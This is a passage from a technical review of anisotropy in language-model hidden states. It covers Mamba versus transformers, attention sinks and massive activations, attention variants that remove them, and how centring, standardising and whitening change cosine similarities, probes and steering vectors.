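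The decline across Mamba layers could occur because they add variance in other directions, without removing the dominant one. Suppose the dominant direction holds 40 of 100 units of variance after an attention layer, and each later Mamba layer adds 20 units in other directions. Its share falls to 33 per cent after one Mamba layer and 29 per cent after two, although its variance hasn't changed.

Attention could also produce the dominant direction through the hidden states of first tokens, which have abnormally large norms in many decoders. These tokens often serve as attention sinks, and Mamba has no attention, so it needs no sink. Attention would then explain the contrast, but the contrast would mostly concern a very small share of tokens. The difference between GPT-2 and BERT in Ethayarajh's study fits this explanation, because GPT-2's first token is an ordinary word, while BERT's is a special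 marker that a sample of words would presumably leave out.

### A common offset in Mamba?

As the artificial offset cloud showed, all three measures can miss a common offset. If Mamba-1.4B's 2,048-dimensional hidden states spread evenly around an offset large enough to give an average cosine of 0.9, their IsoScore would be 1 and their uncentred effective rank would still be about 1,610. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz call Mamba's hidden states highly isotropic, but they don't report average cosines, so their description applies only to the spread around the mean.

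In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) report average cosine similarities for a small model, Mamba-130M. They compared whole sentences rather than individual tokens, and used RoBERTa, a transformer encoder of similar size, as a reference. Most of the sentences came from STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings.

| Sentence vector | STS-B sentences | Ten unrelated sentences |
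|---|---|---|
| Mamba, mean of token outputs | 0.9966 | 0.453 |
| Mamba, token output at the end of each 32-token stretch | 0.9999 | Not reported |
| Mamba, final recurrent state | 0.9992 | 0.9999 |
| RoBERTa, mean of token outputs | 0.9839 | Not reported |
| RoBERTa, marker at the start | 0.9985 | Not reported |

On STS-B, Mamba was at least as anisotropic as the transformer by this measure. But the two values for the mean of Mamba's token outputs, 0.453 and 0.9966, are far apart, even though they describe the same kind of vector from the same model. Averaging over tokens also inflates the cosine. If ten-token sentences share only a corpus-wide offset, and the average cosine between tokens is $a$, the average between sentence means is $10a/(9a+1)$. A value of 0.453 then implies a token-level average of about 0.08, which would mean a small common offset, while 0.9966 implies about 0.97, which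 would mean a very large one.

The choice of pairs may explain part of this gap. The STS-B average covers 1,500 sentence pairs, the size of one of the benchmark's standard sets. If these were the benchmark's rated pairs, many would be close in meaning, so their average cosine would not be a baseline for random sentences. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The paper is also inconsistent about whether 0.9999 describes the recurrent states or the token outputs. These results justify measuring Mamba's offset properly, but they don't establish its size.

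The recurrent state is the only vector whose average cosine is near 1 on both sets of sentences. Wagh and Singh suggest that this is because its old contents decay slowly while new inputs keep adding to it in nearly the same direction. Averaging alone would have a similar effect. If the inputs have an average cosine of 0.1 and the state is a plain average of 100 of them, the average cosine between the states of different texts is about 0.92. Wagh and Singh also removed half of each new contribution's component along the current state, without retraining the model, and the average cosine of its token outputs on STS-B stayed at 0.9999. However, the recurrent state is internal to the block, so a high cosine there doesn't imply one in the hidden states that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured.

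The older and newer findings therefore don't conflict, because they concern different properties. ELMo and AWD-LSTM have common offsets, while the larger Mamba models lack a dominant direction. A common offset can arise without attention, but attention may well be important for the dominant direction in decoders. The most useful missing measurement is the average cosine similarity at each layer of Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, on the same text, with and without first tokens. It would require no new training.

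## Does changing the attention softmax remove it?

When researchers give attention heads a way to output almost nothing, the very large first-token vectors that make one direction dominate in many decoders largely disappear. The effect on the common offset is unknown. Both points bear on Godey and colleagues' conjecture that a revised attention operation could produce sharp attention without distorting the hidden states. Most researchers who have since revised attention were working on other problems, so they rarely measured anisotropy directly.

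### Why a head needs a sink

Softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, so a head that links pronouns to names must output a weighted average of value vectors even when the text has no pronouns. If it spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens, it adds their average value vector, which is mostly noise, to the hidden state. It can avoid this if one token, called an attention sink, has a high score and a value vector close to zero. If that token's score is 10 points above the rest, it gets 96 per cent of the weight, and the output is only about 4 per cent of the other tokens' average value. In decoders, the sink is usually the first token, which is the only one that every token can attend to.

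When a head attends to a sink, its attention is sharp even though it retrieves nothing. BERT's heads often attend to a separator token, so some of the fall in attention entropy during MultiBERT's training may come from idle heads.

The first token may be any ordinary word, so something has to make it stand out. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few coordinates with extremely large values. In one middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest coordinate was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. They call a coordinate a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In this model, these occur in two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

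A feed-forward network, not attention, produces these values. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early feed-forward networks strongly amplify any token whose vector lines up with a trigger direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a single coordinate in the input to one such network. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) provides causal evidence for a trigger direction. It reports that rotating two sink tokens away from the first token's direction removed both their massive activations and the attention they received, and that rotation could also create a new sink at another position.

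Residual connections then carry the massive activations through the middle layers. Before each attention step, Llama 2 divides a hidden state by the root mean square of its 4,096 coordinates. The two massive activations average about 2,557 and −1,507, so the divisor is about 46. Division reduces them to 55 and −32, and a typical coordinate of 0.2 to 0.004. The resulting vector is practically the same whatever the first word was, so the key and value computed from it are too.

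During training, the queries come to point towards this constant key. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's key in Llama 3 8B is shorter than other keys, but its angle to the queries is small enough to give it a high score. Its value vector is also short, so attending to it adds little.

A massive activation thus works like a fixed parameter that the model stores in a token. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations to zero in Llama 2 7B, the model stopped working. Setting them to their average values instead left its WikiText perplexity at 5.47.

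### How one token dominates a layer

One sufficiently long vector creates a dominant direction regardless of where the other vectors point. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove this for the uncentred hidden states of a sequence. Let $x_0$ be the first token's hidden state, and let $c$ be its squared length divided by the total squared length of all the others. Then

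$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2} \;\geq\; \frac{c}{c+1}, \qquad c = \frac{\lVert x_0\rVert^2}{\sum_{i \neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2}$$

The largest squared singular value $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum of squared projections of the tokens onto any one direction. The direction of $x_0$ gives a sum of at least $\lVert x_0\rVert^2$, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge \lVert x_0\rVert^2$.

If one token has length 1,000 and the other 999 have length 10, the long token's squared length is 1,000,000 and the others' squared lengths sum to 99,900. The ratio is $c \approx 10$, so the leading direction accounts for at least 90.9 per cent of the total squared length. Subtracting the mean hardly changes this, because the long token shifts the mean by only a thousandth of its length.

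If all tokens except the long one spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the whole set uses about 1.2 dimensions according to IsoScore, while its effective rank is still about 540. The long token changes the average cosine similarity by at most about 0.002, because only 0.2 per cent of the pairs include it.

Pythia-410M is a real example of this. Machina and Mercer found fairly low average cosines in its middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in layers 5 to 15, the largest singular value of the matrix of token vectors nearly equals the length of the first token's vector, and that this direction accounts for almost all of the matrix. The model therefore has a dominant direction, mostly from one token per text, without a large common offset.

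The first token also explains how anisotropy varies across layers. Massive activations in Llama 2 7B appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. This would produce the middle-layer peak in first-component share that Razzhigaev and colleagues found in decoders. Across six models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.9 between layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector and changes in the entropy of the squared singular values, which is low when one direction dominates.

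To test causation, they removed the first feed-forward network's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of growing to a hundred or more times their length. The proportion of heads with a sink fell from 85–100 per cent to zero, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The paper gives these entropies in bits, which would mean that even at 0.5 one direction still held at least 89 per cent of the squared length. But its graphs label the measure as normalised, so the values are probably fractions of the maximum, and in that case the intervention did remove much of that direction's dominance. The measure does not subtract the mean, so some of the remaining concentration could be an offset common to all the vectors.

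### Giving attention another outlet

Removing a massive activation from a trained model shows what it does, but not why training produces it. For that, researchers have to change attention and train again. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 in which every head has one extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top \;\; k']}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

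The weights still sum to 1, but a head can now put unwanted attention on the extra key $k'$ instead of on a token. The model with this key matched the performance of a standard GPT-2 and had no massive activations. A third model, with a learned sink token at the start of the text, still had them. The sink token passes through the feed-forward networks like any other token, so the model can store massive activations in it, whereas the extra key is already a constant.

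Gu and colleagues tested more variants on a Llama-style model with about 60 million parameters outside the embeddings, trained on 5 billion tokens of the Pile. They count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of its attention on average. Some variants replace the exponential in softmax with the sigmoid function $\sigma$. Without rescaling, the output is $\sum_j \sigma(s_{ij})\,v_j$. If 1,000 tokens all have a score of −10, their sigmoid weights total 0.045, while their softmax weights total 1.

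| Attention | Heads with a sink on the first text token | Massive activations | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | Yes | 3.73 |
| Softmax with a learned sink token | 0% | On the sink token | 3.72 |
| Softmax with an extra key and value | 0.04% | No | 3.72 |
| Softmax with an extra key, value fixed at zero | 0% | No | 3.72 |
| Softmax with an extra value only | 17.5% | Yes | 3.73 |
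| Sigmoid, rescaled to sum to 1 | 30.2% | Yes | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not rescaled | 0.4% | No | 3.70 |

The two sigmoid models are the most useful comparison because they differ only in whether the weights must sum to 1. That requirement, rather than the exponential, produces the sinks. At 1 billion parameters, replacing softmax with sigmoid attention whose weights are not rescaled to sum to 1 reduced the proportion of heads with sinks from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent, with no massive activations and a slightly higher loss (3.10 instead of 3.07). Gu and colleagues measured the ratio that matters for the theorem, which is the length of the first token's vector divided by the average length of the others. Once that ratio is no longer large, the first token can't dominate the layer by itself.

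Larger models can keep softmax and gate each attention head's output instead. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each coordinate of that output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. Numbers near 0 can suppress a head's output when it isn't useful. They compared gates in models trained on 400 billion tokens, with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for any token. In this table, "largest activation" means the maximum in each layer, averaged over layers.

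| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On output, same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| On output, independent of the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The last two gates add much the same non-linearity as the best one, but can't shut off a head's output for particular tokens. They have far less effect, so the best gate seems to work by letting a head output almost nothing.

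In the worked example, shortening the long token from 1,000 to about 89, in proportion to the fall in the largest activation, would cut its share of the total squared length from 91 to 7 per cent. With the gate on the values, its share would be about 12 per cent. Qiu and colleagues write that this gate "does not reduce" attention to the first token, but their figures show a fall from 46.7 to 29.7 per cent. Their broader point holds, since a model can have sinks without activations in the thousands. Presumably, once the gate has shrunk a token's value, attention to that token is harmless even without an enormous hidden state.

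Gating does not prevent sharp attention either. In the last layer, Qiu and colleagues' gated model attended to individual tokens even more strongly than the standard one. This is the combination Godey and colleagues hoped for, at least for massive activations.

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tested two other gate designs in models with 124 million parameters, but neither removed the sink at the first position. In every variant with an extra "phantom" key, the sink moved to that key. These results come from a single random seed, but they agree with the finding of Sun and Gu and their colleagues that an extra key reliably attracts the sink.

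*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measures spread more directly. It compares two versions of Pythia-410M trained on 15 billion tokens, one with a gate on the attention output. Throughout training, the gated model had weaker sinks, and a smaller share of its token covariance lay in directions stronger than would be expected from random data. Gating therefore weakened the directions associated with sinks, but the value vectors remained substantially anisotropic in both models.

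These experiments show that normalised attention without an added key or gate causes massive activations in the decoders tested, and the theorem links these activations to a dominant direction across the layer. Softmax is only part of the cause, since adding a key or a gate removes the massive activations while leaving softmax in place. The experiments don't show whether the ordinary tokens have a dominant direction of their own.

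### Does the common offset go too?

The main results of these intervention studies cover attention sinks, activation size and the concentration of variance. They do not include the average cosine similarity between ordinary tokens, so they cannot show that changing attention removes the common offset.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averages the token vectors of a short text into one vector. The researchers left out the first token because including it gave two such averages a cosine of about 1.000, even for unrelated words. A simple case shows why. If each text has the same first-token vector of length 1,000 and nine perpendicular vectors of length 10, the cosine between the two averages is about 0.999. These cosines compare averages over whole texts, so they don't measure the cosines between individual tokens.

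Attention sinks could plausibly produce a common offset. Sun and colleagues found that sink tokens add nearly the same vector to every token that attends to them. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, the other tokens gradually align with the sink token as depth increases, while the sink token barely changes. If ordinary tokens have an average cosine of $a$ with one fixed direction, their average cosine with each other must be at least about $a^2$. For example, an average of 0.5 with that direction would imply an average of at least about 0.25 between tokens.

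But removing massive activations does not necessarily stop idle heads from adding a shared vector to tokens. In Sun and colleagues' altered GPT-2, the extra value $v'$ can add such a vector, just as the first token did. In Gu and colleagues' model, the extra key's value is fixed at zero, so attending to it adds nothing. Comparing the average cosine between ordinary tokens in these two designs would show how much of the common offset comes from what idle heads add.

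A common offset can exist without massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that the image model MAE has no massive activations, but one of its coordinates is uniformly large on every patch. If that coordinate usually has the same sign, it is a common offset. They also found outlier features, which are coordinates that are large on many tokens, in Llama 2. There were 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them held massive activations.

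BERT provides similar evidence. Its blocks end with layer normalisation, so no token can keep a vector hundreds of times longer than the rest. Its average cosine is still high, so its common offset can't depend on a few giant vectors. When Gu and colleagues trained a decoder with this layout, 13.5 per cent of its heads still had sinks, but massive activations appeared only before the normalisation. The lack of giant vectors after normalisation may be another reason for BERT's small first-component share in Ethayarajh's study.

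Normalisation itself may favour an offset. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes fixed coordinates that are large across tokens and calls them residual sinks. A large coordinate makes normalisation divide the whole vector by a larger number, which shrinks the other coordinates, and models may use this to control their scale. The paper finds residual sinks in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model whose heads have a learned outlet for unwanted attention, but no attention sinks or massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that GPT-OSS still has both on the first token. They suspect this is because its outlet has no learned value, but Gu and colleagues' small model avoided the problem with a value of zero. Because these reports conflict, GPT-OSS is doubtful evidence about what happens once attention sinks are gone.

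### Do data and the optimizer matter?

Sinks depend on training as well as on attention. In Gu and colleagues' standard set-up, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. When they kept the number of steps but cut the training data far below 5 billion tokens, the sinks disappeared. The data also influenced where sinks formed. Replacing the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones moved most of the sinks to the second position, and placing a fixed token at the second or third position made them form there.

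None of this requires rare words in the text the model is reading. Llama 3 8B had sinks in 91 per cent of its heads on random tokens, compared with 99 per cent on natural text, although it had learned from natural text. DNA is a stronger test because it has only four common symbols. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that isotropy collapses in layer 11 of Evo, a DNA model, just as the first token's vector grows. This result only hints at the cause, because Evo has mostly convolutional layers and only a few attention layers, and the researchers did not alter its attention.

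In Gu and colleagues' experiments, batch size had no effect on sinks, and lower learning rates weakened and delayed them. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the proportion of heads with sinks from 18 to 41 per cent, but very strong weight decay removed the sinks and badly damaged the model. In Kulkarni and colleagues' models, stronger weight decay made the unembedding matrix more isotropic. Weight decay can therefore reduce a common offset in one part of a model and encourage a dominant direction in another.

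Gu and colleagues trained all their models with AdamW, so their results don't show whether another optimizer would avoid massive activations. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) argues that softmax causes the attention to the first token and Adam causes the outlying activations. It proposes replacing them with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that the weights can sum to less than 1, and OrthoAdam, which applies orthogonal matrices to the gradients. With these changes, attention to the first token fell from 65 to 3.3 per cent. The kurtosis of the hidden states, a measure of how extreme the largest coordinates are, fell from 1,657 to 3.1, close to a Gaussian distribution's value of 3.

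Adam alone can't cause massive activations, since Gu and colleagues removed them while still using AdamW. Low kurtosis is also weaker evidence of isotropy than it appears, because a rotation can greatly reduce kurtosis without changing any length or angle. For example, a rotation can turn a vector with 1,000 in one coordinate and zero in the rest into one with about 36 in each of 768 coordinates. In the worked example, the same token would still account for 91 per cent of the squared length after a rotation.

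## What each account implies for reading a model's geometry

In the last layer of GPT-2, a cosine similarity of 0.9 between two words means very little, because random pairs of tokens average 0.885 (Timkey and van Schijndel, *All Bark and No Bite*, 2021). Anyone interpreting these similarities has to decide how to treat the part that all the vectors share. The right choice depends on what that part contains, which the three accounts disagree about.

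### What the shared direction would contain

If word frequency causes anisotropy, the shared direction carries information about the training corpus. Subtracting the mean from the final hidden states before applying the unembedding matrix would then remove what makes frequent words more likely than rare ones on average, unless the model has a separate bias term for each word.

Subtracting the mean from an embedding matrix removes less information than projecting out the shared direction. It shifts every row equally, so it preserves the gap between frequent and rare words, which move opposite ways along that direction early in training. Projection sets every row's component along the direction to zero, which removes the gap and the information about word frequency encoded there. After centring alone, two rare words may therefore still look alike mainly because both are rare. Bernas and colleagues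 similarly worry that the geometry people see in a model may reflect mostly syntax and frequency, and meaning less.

If self-attention is the source, the shared direction works more like a bias parameter. It helps produce large attention scores or gives heads a default target when no token is relevant, and a word vector's closeness to it carries no information about the word. Subtracting the direction from saved hidden states is harmless, but subtracting it while the model runs could change what the model attends to. Speech and image transformers should have similar distortions, so they need the same precautions as text models.

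Even on this account, the architecture alone doesn't determine how large the distortion is. *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) compares GPT-2 with the text encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match captions with images. The encoder uses a modified version of GPT-2's architecture, yet its average cosine similarity was below 0.25 in every layer. The two models were trained on different text as well as with different objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the objective's effect.

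If training choices are the source, a cosine from one model can't be compared directly with a cosine from another. Let $a$ be the average cosine between random pairs and $r$ the cosine between two particular vectors after centring. If all the vectors have the same length and their deviations from the mean are perpendicular to it, the raw cosine is

$$\cos(x,y) = a + (1-a)\,r$$

In the 125-million-parameter models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained, $a$ would be about 0.67 with Adam and 0.001 with Coupled Adam. Two words with $r = 0.3$ in both models would have raw cosines of 0.77 and 0.30. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, the pair would count as similar only in the Adam model, although their relation to the rest of the vocabulary is the same in both. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing geometric measures only between models with matched training settings, and using task performance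 alongside those measures.

### Centring, standardising and whitening

The vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine of $99/101 \approx 0.98$. If they come from a large collection with mean $(10,0)$, centring turns them into $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, whose cosine is −1. The original cosine is high because the first coordinate, which they share, is much larger than the second, the only one in which they differ.

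We need to compute the mean over a large collection, because any two different vectors have a cosine of −1 after we subtract their own average. The cosine also depends on which collection we choose. With a mean of $(10,3)$, the vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ would become $(0,-2)$ and $(0,-4)$, and their cosine would be 1.

Centring can't correct a dominant direction. Suppose a set of vectors has a standard deviation of 5 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and two of the vectors deviate from the mean by $(5,1)$ and $(5,-1)$. Their cosine after centring is still 0.92. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with a cosine of 0.

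This works only because the long axis lies along a coordinate. If we rotate the whole cloud by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a variance of 13. Standardising then shrinks them equally and leaves the cosine at 0.92. Whitening handles this case because it uses the full covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\tilde x = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean. The result has a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates, and the cosine is 0 again.

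| Operation | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Differences and distances between vectors; the covariance | The common offset |
| Standardising | Correlations between coordinates | The offset; differences in scale between coordinates |
| Whitening | Whatever an unrestricted linear probe can recover | The offset; all differences in variance; correlations |
| Removing top components | Everything perpendicular to them | All information along them |

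Whitening gives every direction the same variance, whether it carries signal or noise. If only 50 of 768 directions contain anything of interest, they account for 6.5 per cent of the average squared length after whitening, however large their share was before. Whitening also needs a lot of data. With 10,000 independent tokens in 2,048 dimensions, the estimated variances would range from about 0.3 to 2.1 even if every true variance were 1. Any full-rank cloud gets an IsoScore of 1 after whitening on its own covariance, so a perfect score after this step is no evidence about the model.

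### When a few coordinates decide the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel tested how much this matters in practice. A cosine is a sum of contributions, one per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate adds to the average cosine. They ran Wikipedia text through four transformers and sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens. Then they removed the coordinate with the largest contribution, recomputed the cosines, and compared them with the originals. The last column gives the share of variance in the original cosines that the recomputed ones explain.

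| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Variance explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | Over 99% | 12% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | Over 99% |

The last two columns distinguish a common offset from a dominant direction. GPT-2's top coordinate contributes most of the average similarity but little of its variation between pairs, so it acts mainly as an offset. Removing the top three coordinates cuts the explained variance to 23 per cent, so the other two strongly affect which pairs look similar. In BERT's layer 11, a single coordinate both acts as an offset and strongly affects which pairs look similar.

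Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy isn't a global property of the space. That is true in the sense that it isn't spread across all the coordinates. But a common offset always has a single direction, and rotating the space could spread it over all 768 coordinates without changing any cosine. They found that the offset lies close to a few coordinate axes, which is why a remedy as simple as standardising can work.

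These coordinates often respond to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens in the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with one another, while tokens elsewhere averaged 0.62. First tokens therefore can't account for all of GPT-2's common offset.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity also affect the model's predictions. They set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinates barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Even a huge coordinate can have little effect on the predictions, because the softmax cancels its contribution if the unembedding rows have nearly the same value there.

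Their last test used human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. They averaged each word's vector over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising was the most reliable remedy, improving agreement with the ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the troublesome coordinates also have very high variance, as in the $(5,1)$ example. Replacing each vector's coordinates with their ranks helped in every layer, though often by less.

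After these corrections, the last layers matched people's ratings about as well as the middle layers did. Much of the apparent loss of general information about meaning that earlier researchers had found in late layers therefore came from the measure. The ratings were of isolated words, so they don't show that standardising is the best choice for comparing sentences or for finding how context changes a word.

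### Clusters and classes

A model's embeddings can also look anisotropic because they form several separate clusters. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021), Cai, Huang and colleagues found isolated clusters and low-dimensional curved surfaces in the hidden states of language models, and argued that isotropy exists from this perspective. In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues take this to mean that transformers are locally isotropic and may already use their embedding space well.

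Average cosine is a poor test of local isotropy, because subtracting each cluster's own mean brings the average cosine within the cluster close to 0, whatever shape the cluster has. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, used the approximate $I(W)$ instead. After they divided hidden states into 20 clusters and centred each one, the score rose from 0.00005 to 0.26 for BERT and from 0.000003 to 0.60 for RoBERTa. They call both spaces almost isotropic, which overstates the result for BERT, since a perfectly isotropic space would score 1.

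GPT-2's score stayed below $10^{-40}$. Its centred clusters lay along a line, so random pairs had cosines near zero on average even though the cloud was extremely stretched. The score exaggerates the contrast with BERT, because $I(W)$ depends on scale and GPT-2's hidden states are much further apart. But the stretched shape still shows that local isotropy doesn't hold for every transformer.

Rajaee and Pilehvar then removed the top principal components of each cluster. On STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs rated for similarity, this raised GPT-2's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.25 to 0.62. Removing components computed from all the embeddings together gave 0.56. They chose the number of components that performed best on the benchmark's development set, so part of the method's advantage comes from tuning.

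The removed components encoded the structure of the surrounding sentence in clusters of punctuation and common function words, and tense in verbs. In BERT, two uses of a verb with the same meaning but different tenses were originally further apart (14.9) than two with the same tense but different meanings (14.2). After the removal, the uses with the same meaning were closer together (10.3 against 10.5). Removing the components helps a search for similar meanings but harms a study of grammar, so whether they are a distortion depends on the purpose.

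Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that isotropy and good clusters are incompatible. They measure clusters by the silhouette score, which is high when points are close to others in their class and far from the rest. A high score requires small distances within each class, but they argue that isotropy requires large distances between all points. Training a linear classifier also pulls each class together, so it should reduce isotropy.

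They tested this by adjusting the vectors themselves to suit a classifier on four tasks, including film-review sentiment and part-of-speech tagging. Silhouette scores rose and IsoScore fell during training, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. Strong correlations are unsurprising when both quantities move steadily in one run, but the direction was the same on eight further tasks with three models.

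But the general claim is too strong. If equal numbers of points sit at distance 1 from the origin in the positive and negative directions along each of 768 axes, they form 1,536 clusters with perfect silhouettes. Their variance is the same in every direction, so IsoScore is 1. The derivation doesn't account for this case because it drops the denominator that makes IsoScore independent of overall size, an omission that Mickus and Attieh acknowledge.

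The number of classes is what matters. If each of $C$ classes collapses to a point, the points span at most $C-1$ dimensions around their mean, so

$$\text{IsoScore} \leq \frac{C-2}{d-1}$$

whenever $C - 1$ is no larger than $d$. With two classes the score must be 0, and with three classes in the 384 dimensions of their sentence vectors it can't exceed 0.003. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so this limit doesn't force its final hidden states to be anisotropic. A low IsoScore is therefore what we should expect from a good sentiment classifier, but it needs another explanation in a language model.

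Mickus and Attieh suggest that isotropy helps with tasks that rank items by similarity and hurts with tasks that benefit from clusters. They cite a second study by Rajaee and Pilehvar, *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021), in which enforcing isotropy made models worse after fine-tuning for sentence similarity. They conjecture that those models had learned to solve the task by assigning sentences to clusters.

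### Different shapes, similar information

A dominant direction may hold much of the variance but little of the information. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested this on Pythia and Mamba by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a hidden state. They used Wikipedia sentences expressing 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a country's capital. They trained each probe to predict the object of the fact, for example "sitcom" in a sentence about the genre of *The Simpsons*.

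Removing the top principal components lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both architectures, as did keeping only the top components. Probes restricted to the same number of dimensions also performed about equally well. Pythia therefore doesn't seem to store this information in its dominant direction.

Two features of the design limit that conclusion. The probe read the state at the object's own last token, so it may have needed only to recognise the word. The principal components were also calculated separately for each kind of fact, and the top component for one kind need not be the direction that dominates general text, particularly if first tokens produce that dominant direction.

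They next tested whether Pythia and Mamba place the same tokens close together. For each of 10,000 tokens, they found the ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in each model and counted how many the two models shared. The overlap expected by chance is 0.1 per cent, and they report a high overlap at matching depths. Pythia reached this overlap with Mamba after about 4 per cent of training, whereas its IsoScore and first-component share took about 25 per cent to settle.

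Some of the overlap may reflect word identity alone. If a word occurs 11 times in the sample, the nearest neighbours of each occurrence could be the other ten in both models. The overlap would then be perfect even if the models encoded meaning differently. Excluding occurrences of the same word would make the test stricter.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe the measure as unaffected by linear transformations of the space. That is true of rotations and uniform scaling, but stretching one axis can change which vectors are nearest by cosine. Neighbour order does survive a common offset under one useful condition. If all vectors have the same length $\ell$, then

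$$\cos(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}$$

and the distance $\lVert x - y\rVert$ is the same before and after centring. An offset then changes every cosine but not the order of distances between the centred vectors. This is one reason why document search can work tolerably well in an anisotropic space while a fixed similarity threshold fails.

They also compared the models' overall patterns of similarity using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs identically up to rotation and scale. After whitening, CKA between Pythia and Mamba was higher for tokens from a single kind of fact than for general web text. Sample size could create part of that gap, because two unrelated isotropic clouds in 2,048 dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.67 with 1,000 examples but only 0.17 with 10,000. Without whitening, the averages were 0.78 for single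 kinds of fact and 0.52 for web text. This comparison is less vulnerable to the sample-size problem because Pythia's variance is concentrated in few directions, which lowers the CKA expected by chance.

### Steering vectors, probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers add steering vectors to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. They often compute a steering vector by averaging the states for prompts that show the behaviour and subtracting the average for prompts that don't. The common offset is in both averages, so it cancels. For example, if the averages are $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, with an offset of $(10,0)$, their difference is $(0,2)$, which contains only the contrast. The first average alone has a cosine of 0.995 with the offset, so adding it would mostly strengthen what every state already shares.

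First tokens can distort the difference between two prompts' average states when the prompts differ in length. Suppose a first token's vector has length 1,000 and ordinary vectors have length 10. The first token then adds a vector of length 100 to the average of a ten-token prompt, but only 50 to that of a twenty-token prompt. The difference of 50 is five times the length of an ordinary vector, and it reflects only prompt length. Leaving out the first token, or taking every state from the same position relative to the end, avoids the problem.

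Linear probes with a learned constant are almost immune to a common offset. For a probe with weights $w$ and an offset $c$,

$$w \cdot (x - c) + b = w \cdot x + (b - w \cdot c)$$

so changing the constant does the same work as centring. Differences in variance matter more, because most probes have a penalty on large weights. To turn a feature with values of ±0.1 into scores of ±1, a probe needs a weight of 10 and pays a squared penalty of 100. After standardising, the weight is 1 and so is the penalty. A probe can therefore miss a feature in a low-variance direction and find it after rescaling, although the information was there all along.

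A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs each hidden state from a small number of learned features, which researchers then try to interpret. Most designs include a learned constant vector that can represent an offset shared by all hidden states. Without that vector, some features would have to be active on every token to reproduce the offset.

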